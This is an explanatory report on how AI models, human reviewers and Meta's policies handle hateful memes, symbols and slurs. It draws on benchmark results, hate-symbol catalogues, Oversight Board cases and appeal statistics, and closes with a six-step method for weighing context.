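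The models produced both false positives and false negatives. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish", and LLaVA's explanation described a derogatory statement that wasn't there. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2-7B passed a meme that put the caption "family trip in Mexico" on a photograph of a distressed migrant family at the border. Qwen2 identified the border agent and the migrants, and its explanation mentioned that the caption might be ironic, but it still classified the meme as not hateful.

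Recall, the share of hateful memes caught, ranged from 32% to 57% across the four models. GPT-4o mini had the highest recall after seeing three worked examples, but it also wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless memes. In a feed where 2% of memes are hateful, only about 4% of the memes flagged by a judge with those rates would be hateful. With the same examples, Qwen2 wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless memes but caught only 32% of the hateful ones. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems are likely to do better.

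Showing a model examples didn't always help. LLaVA recognised Nazi soldiers in one photograph and called the meme hateful, but after seeing three unrelated examples it described the same photograph as an old picture of people doing nothing wrong. Models could also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children, but it objected to a neutral part of the caption and ignored the phrase that made the meme racist. That would count as a success in an accuracy score, though the model could easily fail on the next meme with the same joke.

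People also need shared background to interpret memes. Three native Arabic speakers used common guidelines to label the 5,000 Arabic memes in *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), and they agreed very closely on which were hateful (a kappa of 0.91). Kmainasi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators from five countries agreed on meme labels only 74% of the time, and annotators from the United States and India only 67%.

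The Arabic set may still contain too few of the hardest cases. Kmainasi and colleagues discarded memes with no readable text, which excluded any that depend on a picture or gesture alone. They also used a language model, Gemma 3, to estimate which memes were hateful before choosing the 5,000, so coded hatred that Gemma didn't detect was less likely to be included.

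## What happens when a list of hate symbols is used as a rule?

The easiest way to teach a judge about hateful codes is to give it a list. Campaign groups and governments have published such lists for decades, mainly to help people recognise symbols they might overlook. Platforms also keep their own lists and use them to decide what to remove. Those decisions require knowing how often a symbol is hateful, not just that it can be.

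### What hate-symbol databases record

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, launched its hate-symbol database, Hate on Display, in 2000 to help police officers, school officials and others recognise extremist activity. Firstpost reported that the database had nearly 200 entries in 2019, and a 2026 version has 231. The ADL sorts them into nine topics, including numbers, hand signs and the symbols of white supremacist prison gangs. An entry typically shows the symbol, gives its name and any alternative names, and briefly explains what it means and who uses it.

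ADL warns readers of every entry to judge the symbol in context, and adds specific warnings to some. For example, Ku Klux Klan members use 311 to mean three elevens, or KKK, because K is the eleventh letter, but 311 is also the name of a Nebraska rock band with no connection to hate. The database also lists 12, 13, 14, 18 and 28, so a filter that searched for every entry would flag birthdays, bus routes and football scores.

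German catalogues have similar contents. Agentur für soziale Perspektiven's *Versteckspiel* ("hide-and-seek") covers the lifestyle, symbols and codes of neo-Nazi and far-right groups. It grew from 41 pages in 2011 to 76 in 2017, according to a library record. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, publishes its own catalogue, *Rechtsextremismus* (2022). An earlier edition, *Rechtsextremismus* (2018), warns that some of the signs can be harmless and legal in their original setting. Vielfalt-Mediathek (2020), an online library of anti-discrimination material, describes codes as only pointers to someone's politics, which readers must weigh alongside what they know of the person.

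These warnings are sensible, but they don't cover how often people use a symbol innocently, where they do so, or when the hateful meaning arose. Most entries give none of this information, though a few give some. bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, notes that practically nobody outside the neo-Nazi scene uses the white-power fist. ADL dates "271k", a Holocaust deniers' code for a false death toll, to about 2024, so a judge has good reason to read "271k" in a 2015 post about house prices as an ordinary number.

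A database is also a poor guide to a symbol's usual meaning because of how symbols are added. When ADL added the OK gesture in 2019, its director of extremism research, Oren Segal, told reporters that there was now "enough of a volume of use for hateful purposes", according to the Daily Herald. That test is sensible for a reference work, but it considers the number of hateful uses, not their share. If 1,000 white supremacists and ten million other people post the gesture, it passes the test although only about one use in 10,000 is hateful. Segal himself stressed the importance of context in WHYY's *The ‘OK’ hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate*.

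When the Oversight Board asked ADL for advice about two symbols in ADL's catalogue, ADL opposed treating either as automatically hateful. The Odal rune is a letter from an old Germanic alphabet, and two Waffen-SS divisions used it as a badge. The Kolovrat is an Eastern European sunwheel that some Russian neo-Nazis use in place of a swastika. ADL (2025) said that harmless uses of the Odal rune are more common than hateful ones, and that a universal ban would be wrong. If harmless uses are also more common on Instagram, a rule that removed every Odal rune would be wrong more than half the time. ADL couldn't tell which kind of use was more common for the Kolovrat, because it is mostly used in Eastern Europe. An AI judge that has only a catalogue of hate symbols is unlikely to do better than ADL, which wrote one.

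### Meta's three groups of designated symbols

Meta has its own list of designated symbols, which it treats as standing for a banned group or ideology. It won't publish the names of the hate groups it bans because it says this would help people get around the rules and could endanger its employees. So the best public account of how the list of symbols works is the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (June 2025), a decision for which Meta answered the Board's questions.

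Meta sorts the symbols into three groups, which determine whether routine reviewers can remove a post or must escalate it to specialists who have more time and information.

| | Notorious symbols (group 1) | Mostly hateful symbols (group 2) | Often innocent symbols (group 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very short list | Much larger list | Very short list |
| Test for inclusion | Well known as standing for a banned group, which uses it heavily | Appears mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology | Linked to a banned group but also common in harmless settings |
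| Known example | None disclosed | Kolovrat | Odal rune |
| Routine review | Breaks the rules in itself | Breaks the rules unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion | Allowed, unless specialists find a hateful context on escalation |
| Picture with no caption or context | Removed, with a strike if the symbol is the main subject | Removed without a strike | Removed without a strike |
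| Post that glorifies, supports or represents a banned group or ideology | Removed with a strike | Removed with a strike | Removed with a strike |

The grouping is much better than a single list because it allows for symbols that are usually innocent and reserves the most severe treatment for those that hardly ever are. It also saves specialists from having to look at every Kolovrat.

Meta's treatment of pictures without captions is harder to defend. Its policy lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn banned groups, but Meta removes the post if they don't make their intention clear. That default makes some sense for a symbol that is mostly hateful, but very little for the Odal rune. Someone who posts an uncaptioned holiday photograph of a carved rune has given no sign of sympathy for Nazism, yet under the rule as Meta described it, Meta should remove the photograph. This may be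 rare in practice, because such a photograph would presumably have to reach the specialists first.

"Mostly" is also a loose standard for the largest group, since it could mean 95% of the posts with a symbol or only 55%. Meta hasn't published the threshold it uses or its evidence for any particular symbol, so outsiders can't check whether the Kolovrat, which ADL was unsure about, belongs in this group. The exception for political discussion should prevent some wrongful removals.

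### Three posts with two symbols

The Board's decision concerned three Instagram posts that Meta referred to it in November 2024. Meta removed two of them, but only after choosing them for referral.

The oldest post, from April 2016, showed a blonde woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face. The scarf had the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat on it. In the caption, the user said they were proud to be Slavic, called the Kolovrat a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love, hoped that their "people will wake up" and promised to follow their dreams "to the death".

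Meta interpreted the post's Slavic pride as racist chauvinism and removed the post as a "reference" to white nationalism. Most Board members agreed with the removal but thought the post went further and glorified white nationalism. A minority would have left it up. They argued that Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, that the post posed no direct risk of imminent violence, and that Meta could have stopped recommending it instead of deleting it.

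The word "Army" is the majority's best evidence, since it is hard to explain as an interest in folklore. The minority has the stronger argument about risk, because the post had fewer than 100 views in more than eight years.

The next post, from October 2024, was easier to judge. In a series of selfies, a woman wore an iron cross with a swastika on it and a T-shirt with an assault rifle and the words "Defend Europe", a slogan of white supremacist and anti-migrant groups. The caption contained an Odal rune, the slogan as a hashtag, heart emojis, a flexed bicep and a rifle made of typed symbols. The Board accepted that each cue might be allowed on its own, but found that together they explicitly glorified white supremacy.

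Some of those cues are weak. The Board counted the T-shirt's Fraktur lettering, but this old German typeface also appears on newspaper mastheads and beer labels. The hashtag only repeats the slogan on the shirt. The swastika on the necklace is much stronger evidence. Together with the rifle and the slogan, it makes an innocent reading unlikely, and the rune adds almost nothing to that evidence.

The remaining post, from February 2024, had the same rune and stayed up. A user was selling prints of an Odal rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a German nationalist writer who criticised the Nazi Party. The caption gave an early history of the rune that left out the Nazis, and called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family". Meta found the quotation hard to assess but saw no clear reference to Nazism. The Board agreed, and thought the sword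 alone wasn't enough to break the rules.

This case was closer than the Board's brief reasoning suggests. According to *Odal rune*, an entry in the investigative group Bellingcat's glossary of extremist symbols, hate groups use the rune to represent kinship and homeland, which is nearly what the caption said. But an artist selling prints to modern pagans could easily write the same caption, and ADL estimates that only a minority of Norse pagans are racist. With the evidence this evenly balanced, the fact that most uses of the rune are harmless favours leaving the post up.

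The grouping of the symbols probably affected the outcomes too. The 2016 post and the prints both combined an old symbol with talk of heritage or ancestry and a hint of violence. Meta presumes that a Kolovrat is hateful, so the user needed an innocent context to keep the post up. Specialists could remove the prints only if they found a hateful context, because Meta presumes that an Odal rune is innocent. If the symbols had swapped groups, Meta might well have decided both cases the other way, although the Board's majority relied on the wording of the posts and not on the list.

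### What counts as a "reference"

Meta removed the 2016 post under a rule its users couldn't read in full. The public policy banned "unclear references" to hateful ideologies. Meta's internal definition of a reference was broader and included positive references, incidental depictions, photos without captions, unclear satire and symbols. The Board asked Meta to publish the internal definition.

Just Security's *Vague by Design?*, a commentary on the decision, considers the two removals defensible but argues that publishing the definition wouldn't be enough. Its example is a historical photograph with a Kolovrat in the background, which Meta could remove as an incidental depiction even though the public policy wouldn't have warned the user. The commentary also finds that the public policy contradicts itself. In two places Meta commits to removing unclear references to hateful ideologies, in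 a third it says it "may" remove them, and in a fourth it mentions only "explicit" glorification, support and representation.

Human reviewers have internal guidance for resolving conflicts between passages in the public policy. A language model given only the public text in its prompt would have to choose between the passages, and might choose differently from one post to the next. The resulting errors would look like a failure to understand symbols, even though the policy caused them.

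### Lists without error rates

The Board worried that Meta was removing too many harmless posts with designated symbols, but couldn't establish how many because Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data on this part of its enforcement. Meta told the Board that it had never completed a systematic audit of the notorious symbols or the often innocent ones, though it continuously updates the large group of mostly hateful symbols.

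Without such data, Meta can't easily tell which entries cause the most wrongful removals, and these aren't necessarily the least accurate entries. Suppose Meta removes every post that contains either of two symbols. One appears in 100,000 posts, of which 90% are hateful, and the other in 1,000 posts, of which 60% are hateful. The more accurate entry causes 10,000 wrongful removals, and the less accurate one causes 400.

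The Board made four recommendations, which Meta doesn't have to accept:

- publish the internal definition of "references";
- set evidence-based criteria for adding symbols and choosing their group, and audit the whole list periodically;
- build an alert for spikes in wrongful removals involving designated symbols;
- explain publicly how Meta creates and enforces the list, including when it gives strikes.

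The audit was also meant to find missing symbols, particularly from regions that Meta has neglected. Consultation may not be enough to find them. The three posts came from users in Germany and Central and Eastern Europe, or concerned those places. But of the 100 public comments the Board received, 95 came from the United States and Canada, and only one came from Europe.

Meta replied that August in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), agreeing to publish the definition and promising to assess whether the other three were feasible. Its next progress report, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, appeared in March 2026 with an introduction by Turner (2026). The appendix still listed all four as in progress and described work on the alert as at an early stage.

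### How a Kenyan political insult stayed on the list

Lists of slurs have the same weakness, and words can change meaning faster than symbols do. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns "tugeges", from a Kikuyu word for someone who stares in confusion. During Kenya's 2022 election, people used it for Kikuyu voters they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili-speaking markets in January 2024 because it considered the word an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people.

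By then the word was becoming a more general insult for people who follow politicians blindly, whatever their ethnicity. Before an African Union election in February 2025, a Facebook user commented that a statement by Kenya's former deputy president, a Kikuyu, was meant for "tugeges", meaning the politician's supporters. Meta's software found the word, deleted the comment and gave the user a strike. The user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal.

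In June 2025 the Board asked Meta why the word was on the list. Meta investigated, found that people now also used it to criticise politicians in their political roles, and removed it from the list in July. Meta restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. The word had been on the list for about 18 months, and the Board thought it arguably shouldn't have qualified even when Meta added it.

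Meta had some reason for caution. Hate speech contributed to the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, which killed about 1,200 people. In June 2024 Kenya's social cohesion agency called the word hurtful and dehumanising, though it did not ban it or include it in its hate-speech lexicon. But a general insult in a political argument is different from an ethnic attack, and the list gave the software no way to distinguish them.

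The appeal failed because the moderator used the same list as the software. Both followed Meta's internal guidance, so an accuracy check that compared their decisions with the list would have counted both as correct. The Board compared the comment with Meta's published definition of a slur, a word that inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, and found that "tugeges" didn't meet it. To find this kind of error, an auditor has to check the list's entries as well as the decisions based on them.

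Meta audits its slur lists, but how often depends on its resources. The 2025 audit, which covered Swahili, began only after the Board's questions had led Meta to remove "tugeges" from its list. According to its March 2026 update, Meta had since asked outside partners in high-risk countries which terms to add, and planned to consult them about contested terms in the following months. It should also ask them which terms to remove, because a list that people only add to will flag more and more ordinary speech.

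The timing of the automation made the mistake more harmful. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on automatic detection of hateful conduct, but it kept automatic detection and removal in Kenya because campaigning for the 2027 election had already started. The Board understood the decision but warned that it could lead to overly broad removals. Keeping an outdated political insult on the list does the most harm during a campaign, when people have the most reason to use the term.

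### One wrong image, many removals

Meta can also act on copies of an image without reviewing each one. When reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a media-matching bank, a collection of known images and videos. The system converts the image into a string of data called a hash, compares other posts with that hash and acts on the matches. Depending on its settings, a bank can delete a match, cover it with a warning or protect it from removal. It can check new posts as people upload them or search old ones.

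A matching bank automatically repeats decisions about content, whether they were right or wrong. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon that altered the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. A reviewer later added the cartoon by mistake to a matching bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 the system deleted the user's post, along with other copies. Users appealed against 215 of those removals and won 210 times.

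As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that kind of bank. If each reviewer wrongly approved 5% of harmless images for the bank and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one harmless image in 400. But reviewers who misunderstand the same crest or joke will make the same mistake, as the two social work students in Chicago did with gang signs. The successful appeals also alerted Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, and Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case.

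Matching is especially risky for symbols with more than one meaning, because the hash represents only the picture. If the vandal and the congregation post identical photographs of the painted synagogue door, both have the same hash. A reviewer who correctly judges the vandal's post and banks the photograph can therefore cause the system to delete the congregation's copy too. Banking is safer for material that is hateful in any setting, which is true of few pictures of symbols.

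The public knows little about how often this happens. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of cartoons it had removed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, couldn't tell from public information whether Meta's banks included hashes from a database that technology companies share (CDT (2022)). In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the figures would mislead without the context that other parts of the system might correct a bank's mistakes. That is a reason to publish the context as well, and the cartoon case shows that those corrections can fail.

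Meta described some useful repairs. Staff can move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which stops the system from deleting it again. Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker" that, after a few successful appeals, paused enforcement against a group of matching posts until someone reviewed the image. This is better than an alert alone because the removals stop even if nobody reads the alert.

When the Board proposed its alert for designated symbols in 2025, Meta replied that it already had one. Its system detects when a banked image starts matching many harmless posts, and it covers symbols along with everything else in the banks for dangerous organisations. That would help if someone had banked a popular image by mistake. The system would be less likely to detect an image that wrongly matched a few posts every week, because the matches wouldn't spike.

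The existing alert also covers only the banks, which hold images and videos. If reviewers wrongly removed hundreds of different photographs of Kolovrats, no single entry in a bank would account for the errors. The alert couldn't have caught the mistake about "tugeges" either, because that was a word in a comment.

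## What do appeal records show about over-enforcement?

Meta publishes no error rate for any single word or symbol, so outsiders learn about wrongful removals mainly from people who appeal. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five such appeals, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. The users posted between April and November 2025, only one of them in English. Meta removed all five posts as hateful conduct, then restored them after the Board asked about them.

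### Five posts and the cues Meta missed

On a Greek podcast, a drag queen used the Greek equivalent of the f-word to describe their own walk, clothes and behaviour, so the slur targeted only the speaker. A Turkish speaker filming a walk through Berlin called themselves a similar word in Turkish and joked about shocking other Turks in the city. A commenter in Ecuador greeted a friend as "my cholo" and sent them affection in the same sentence, though the term has long been used to demean poorer people of Indigenous or mixed descent. In an American rap battle, a white rapper repeated a Black opponent's lines but replaced the n-word with "cracker", an insult for white people, in phrases such as "one of my crackers". A Hindi video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whom the caption called the "first fear" of British rule. "Chamar" can be a caste insult against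 Dalits, but here it was part of his name.

All five posts contained the evidence needed to judge them, so they are easier than the one about the new neighbours at number 12, where a judge would need to know who was writing.

Recognising self-reference would have cleared the Greek and Turkish speakers, but not the Ecuadorian commenter, who was addressing someone else, or the Indian user, who was naming a historical figure. Meta's published policy allows slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way" when the intent is clear. The Ecuadorian commenter's greeting to a friend does not clearly fit that wording. Meta restored the comment because Ecuadorians often use "cholo" as an endearment, which the policy doesn't mention. A language model with only the policy in its prompt could follow the text carefully and still remove the greeting.

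The Board doesn't say whether software or people removed the five posts, so the removals are evidence about Meta's moderation as a whole and can't show how a particular model performs.

### The same mistake since 2021

The Oversight Board found the same error in 2022, in a case called Reclaiming Arabic Words. An Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men. It wrote in the caption, in Arabic and English, that it aimed to "reclaim" the power of these words. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it once more after an internal review. Three moderators had judged that the post broke the rules, although its caption closely matched the wording of the exception for such uses.

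The Board thought the guidance might be at fault, since Meta gave moderators instructions in English for judging posts in other languages. It recommended translating the instructions into the Arabic dialects the moderators used. By the time of the next case, Meta had taken no further action on that recommendation.

That case, the Oversight Board's *Heritage of Pride*, concerned a photograph of a man whose sign demanded that people call him "Mr" followed by the f-word. The caption quoted James Baldwin on love and praised "infinite queer beauty". Meta removed the post, which had about 37,000 views, even though the account was verified and eligible for cross-check, Meta's programme of additional review for selected accounts. The user posted it in January 2022, and the decision came in December 2023, according to Meta's *Heritage of Pride* (2023).

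In May 2024, a drag performer posted a video of a show, thanked the people who had helped, and jokingly described themselves with a form of the f-word. Meta removed the post. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, the performer explained that such posts help them get bookings, so a performer can lose income as well as an audience when a post is wrongly removed.

Two more errors involved carousels, Instagram posts with several images under one caption. In January 2025 a user in Argentina posted a political poem as a series of text images, one of which contained reclaimed slurs. Moderators assessed only that image, according to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*. In *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, the Board considered it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to recognise the permitted use without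 the rest of the poem.

The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* covers nine images that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025 about older lesbian couples whose families and neighbours had passed them off as close friends. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a slur for lesbians that many Brazilian lesbians have reclaimed, but Meta mistakenly removed a different image, which had no slur in it. The Board doesn't explain how that happened. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media advocacy group, told Wiggins (2026), in *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*, that the case was part of a "repeated pattern" and that Meta should fix the problem across the company.

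An AI judge that receives one image at a time would have the same difficulty with the Argentine poem as the human reviewer did. Meta could solve that part of the problem by showing reviewers, human or AI, the whole post. In March 2026, Meta was still in the early stages of considering whether its moderators should see entire carousels.

### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe decides thousands of cases, many more than the Board, but explains them in less detail. It is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and reviews whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, which is the test for over-enforcement and under-enforcement. Platforms don't have to follow its decisions.

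Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 10,200 decisions, but the Centre saw the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of them. In the other 7,378, the platform did not provide the content within the time limit, normally 30 days, so the Centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour. Most of these default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile text.

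An error rate has to exclude default decisions because nobody has judged the posts. A platform that moderated perfectly but never answered the Centre's messages would lose every case by default. When the Centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including default decisions would raise that to 88%. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), an earlier edition, led with a figure of more than three-quarters. That figure included defaults, so it made the platforms look worse than the reviewed cases alone would justify.

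Facebook also handles complaints itself. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the outcomes of those complaints in the European Union for the first half of 2025. The table shows how often users won through each process, excluding the Centre's default decisions.

| Decision that users challenged | Complaints to Facebook | Disputes at the Centre |
|---|---|---|
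| Removing a post as hate speech | 22,804 of 197,216 (12%) | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Removing a post under rules on dangerous organisations | 35,083 of 86,075 (41%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Leaving up a reported post | 190,252 of 1,942,363 (10%), all rules | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%), hate speech only |

The Facebook percentages are approximate, since some of the restored posts relate to complaints from earlier periods.

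Users did much better at the Centre, probably partly because people take a dispute to an outside body when they feel sure of their case. The Centre may also examine cases more carefully. It took 65 days on average, while Meta's median time for deciding a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. The figures don't show how much either factor contributed.

In both columns, users won more often against removals under the rules on dangerous organisations than against removals for hate speech. It is unclear from these figures whether Meta's list of designated symbols contributed to the difference. The rules on dangerous organisations cover those symbols, such as the Kolovrat, but they also cover praise for terrorists and criminal gangs, and neither source gives the number of disputed posts that contained a symbol. The Centre's 61% is also imprecise. With only 36 cases, chance alone could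 move it by about 16 percentage points either way.

The 70% figure for hate speech left online comes from a much larger sample, but organisations that work on hate speech chose which posts to contest, and some were collecting examples to show regulators. More than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed about content left up came from just three such organisations: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of its cases and with "NEVER AGAIN" in 64%.

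Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the posts compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes and agreed with the group every time. This is good evidence that Instagram left up obvious racism, but it doesn't show what share of the comments on the match were racist, or what share of the racist ones Instagram had already caught.

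These organisations may also get better service than ordinary users do. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content digiQ reported in 2025 through channels reserved for experts. Through the ordinary reporting route, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report, while TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online. Meta says it took a median of 9.2 hours to act on such reports across the EU in the first half of 2025. The two sets of figures cover different reports and periods, which may explain some of the gap between 41 days and 9.2 hours, but probably not all of it.

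Winning a dispute at the Centre often has no effect on what the platform does. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

### How "under 0.1%" and "one in ten" can both be true

Meta's own error figures can sound reassuring or alarming. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of all removals.

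Both can be true because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Suppose people post 100,000 items and Meta removes 900 of them, 90 by mistake. One removal in ten is wrong, but the wrong removals are only 0.09% of all posts. In general, the share of all posts that a platform wrongly removes is *r*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the share of posts it removes and *p* is its precision. If *r* is below 1%, as Meta says, a precision of 90% keeps the result under 0.1%.

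The smaller figure is the right one for estimating how likely a random post is to be removed by mistake. It is nearly useless for judging the removals themselves, because most posts are things like birthday wishes and pictures of dinner, which come nowhere near breaking a rule. Many people can also lose posts even when the percentage is tiny. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, which together come to over half a million a day.

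Meta acknowledged that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, Meta put precision on Instagram at about 92%, up from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 and close to Facebook's 91%.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company gets these figures. Reviewers take a sample of removals and label each as right or wrong. Sometimes two people review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The large advantage over counting successful appeals is that the sample can include removals nobody contested. But reviewers who judge by Meta's own policies could still miss a mistake in the policies themselves, such as the listing of "tugeges". The measure covers most enforcement actions, but not yet all.

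A figure for all rules combined also hides almost any error that affects only a small group. At the precision Meta reported, 52.7 million wrongful removals imply at least 490 million removals in the quarter. Suppose people posted a million reclaimed slurs that quarter and Meta wrongly removed half of them. Correcting all 500,000 mistakes would raise Meta's overall precision by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The Oversight Board likewise argued in Reclaiming Arabic Words that Meta must consider the effects on particular marginalised groups as well as its overall performance.

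Precision also leaves out everything a platform fails to remove. After Meta cut back on automatic detection in January 2025, it acted on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A platform that removes only the most obvious cases should have higher precision because it makes fewer wrongful removals, but it will also leave more hatred online.

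### Who appeals and which cases count

Facebook removed 923,388 posts for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025 and received 197,216 complaints about such removals, about one for every five. It restored 22,804 posts, about 2.5% of the number it removed. If the removals nobody complained about were mistaken as often as Facebook found the others to be, about 12% of all removals would be mistakes. The true error rate could be far from either figure. Many users who don't complain probably know they broke the rules, which would make 12% too high. Others may not understand the notice or may expect to lose, and Facebook can also reject a valid complaint, as Meta's moderator did with "tugeges".

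Differences between languages are just as hard to interpret. Users got back 23.1% of the Italian content that Facebook's automated systems had acted on, compared with 10.7% of the English and 6.0% of the Romanian. The software may be worst at Italian, Italians may appeal more often, or Romanians may find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. These rates cover all of Facebook's rules, and Meta cautions that not every restored post was an error and that not every error leads to a restoration.

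The Board's cases are even less like a random sample. The Board "cannot hear every appeal" (Oversight Board, *Board to Examine Removals of Legitimate Speech in Argentinian Political Poem Case*), so it favours those that could affect many users or that raise important policy questions. The five posts of June 2026 were also part of a "summary decision", a short procedure that the Board uses only when Meta has already admitted a mistake. Meta was therefore certain to be wrong in all five cases, so the result can't serve as an error rate.

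Some errors leave no record, because a user who has lost one post may avoid the word in the next. The records also cover only moderation on social networks, so they provide almost no evidence about guard models, graders or assistants.

No published series separates reclaimed slurs from other slurs, or religious swastikas from Nazi ones. Meta reports appeals and restorations for hateful conduct as a whole, and the Centre groups all hate speech together. In September 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish its internal accuracy audits for hate speech in a form that allowed comparisons between languages. Meta first offered to give the Board accuracy data confidentially, then postponed the assessment while it changed its enforcement. In March 2026 Meta reported the first version of a new measurement system, but it had still not shared the data when the Board decided the five cases that June.

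Even so, the Board's cases are strong evidence that Meta over-enforces its rule on slurs. Meta admitted the errors, most of the posts made their intent plain, and the mistakes recurred over four years in at least seven languages. That pattern is hard to explain as the mistakes of a few moderators. But the cases don't show how common the errors are, because the Board could have found this many whether Meta wrongly removed a few thousand reclaimed slurs a year or a few million.

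The appeal records are even weaker evidence of over-enforcement for symbols. The removal of the Colombian police cartoon was a clear error, but the Board agreed with Meta about all three posts with a Kolovrat or an Odal rune. No figure from Meta or the Centre supports the claim that platforms routinely remove religious swastikas.

The evidence of under-enforcement rests on more cases. In one year, an outside body confirmed more than 1,000 cases in which a platform had left up hate speech after someone reported it, many of them in languages such as Slovak and Polish. But the 70% and 45% figures don't show that platforms leave up hatred more often than they remove legitimate posts, because campaigners and individual users chose which cases went into those percentages.

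A judge that ignores context can remove a drag performer's joke and also leave up an insult that contains no listed word, so evidence of one error is not evidence against the other.

### Letting users explain what they meant

A judge can get more context by asking the person who posted. In 2021 the Board overturned the removal of a meme that mocked denial of the Armenian genocide, and recommended that Meta let users say in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), people have been able to add an explanation to appeals on Facebook since August 2023 and on Instagram since November 2023. The feature covers every policy, not just hateful conduct. In February 2024, the two platforms received more than 7.3 million appeals.

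The Board counts its recommendation as only partly implemented because Meta hasn't told it which countries and languages have the feature. The Board also asked Meta to give human reviewers priority access to appeals that rely on an exception. In its March 2026 update, nearly five years after the Board's decision, Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible and listed the work as "long term".

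A user's explanation could be very useful in judging some posts. In their appeals to the Board, the Greek user described using slurs "as a form of empowerment" and the Ecuadorian user described a greeting to a friend. A judge that didn't know the local meaning of "cholo" would get the missing context from the second explanation. Language models could read such statements in millions of appeals, which human reviewers can't easily do, and Meta is already moving much of its review work to them.

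A text box may not be enough, however. After introducing the feature, Meta still removed the drag performer's post and the five posts from 2025, and restored them only when the Board intervened. The Board doesn't say whether those users had the feature or used it in their appeals to Meta, so reviewers may have read their explanations and not been persuaded, or may never have seen any.

Users can also lie in their appeals. The man at number 10 could claim to be one of the new residents at number 12. A reviewer who accepted every such claim would restore his abuse along with the residents' joke, so reviewers need to check the claim against the rest of the post and the account's history. That takes longer than quickly rereading the sentence, which is a good argument for the priority review that Meta has yet to introduce.

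## How should a model weigh context when the meaning is uncertain?

A user's explanation is evidence, and a judge has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the rest of the post. The same is true of captions, slogans and friendly replies, since each makes one meaning more likely without settling the question. Probability theory has a standard method for combining such evidence, and decision theory has one for choosing a response when the meaning is still uncertain.

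### Six steps from symbol to response

Suppose an Instagram user posts a photograph of an Odal rune carved on a door. A judge could work through six steps:

1. Identify the symbol. Is it an Odal rune, or just a decorative loop?
2. List its live meanings, the ones people use now. The rune is a letter of an old alphabet, an emblem for some modern pagans and a badge for neo-Nazis.
3. Estimate the base rate. Of the posts with this rune in this setting, how many are hateful?
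4. Weigh the cues in the caption, the rest of the picture, the replies and the account.
5. Compare the costs of removing a harmless post and leaving up a hateful one.
6. Choose a response, which may be something milder than removal.

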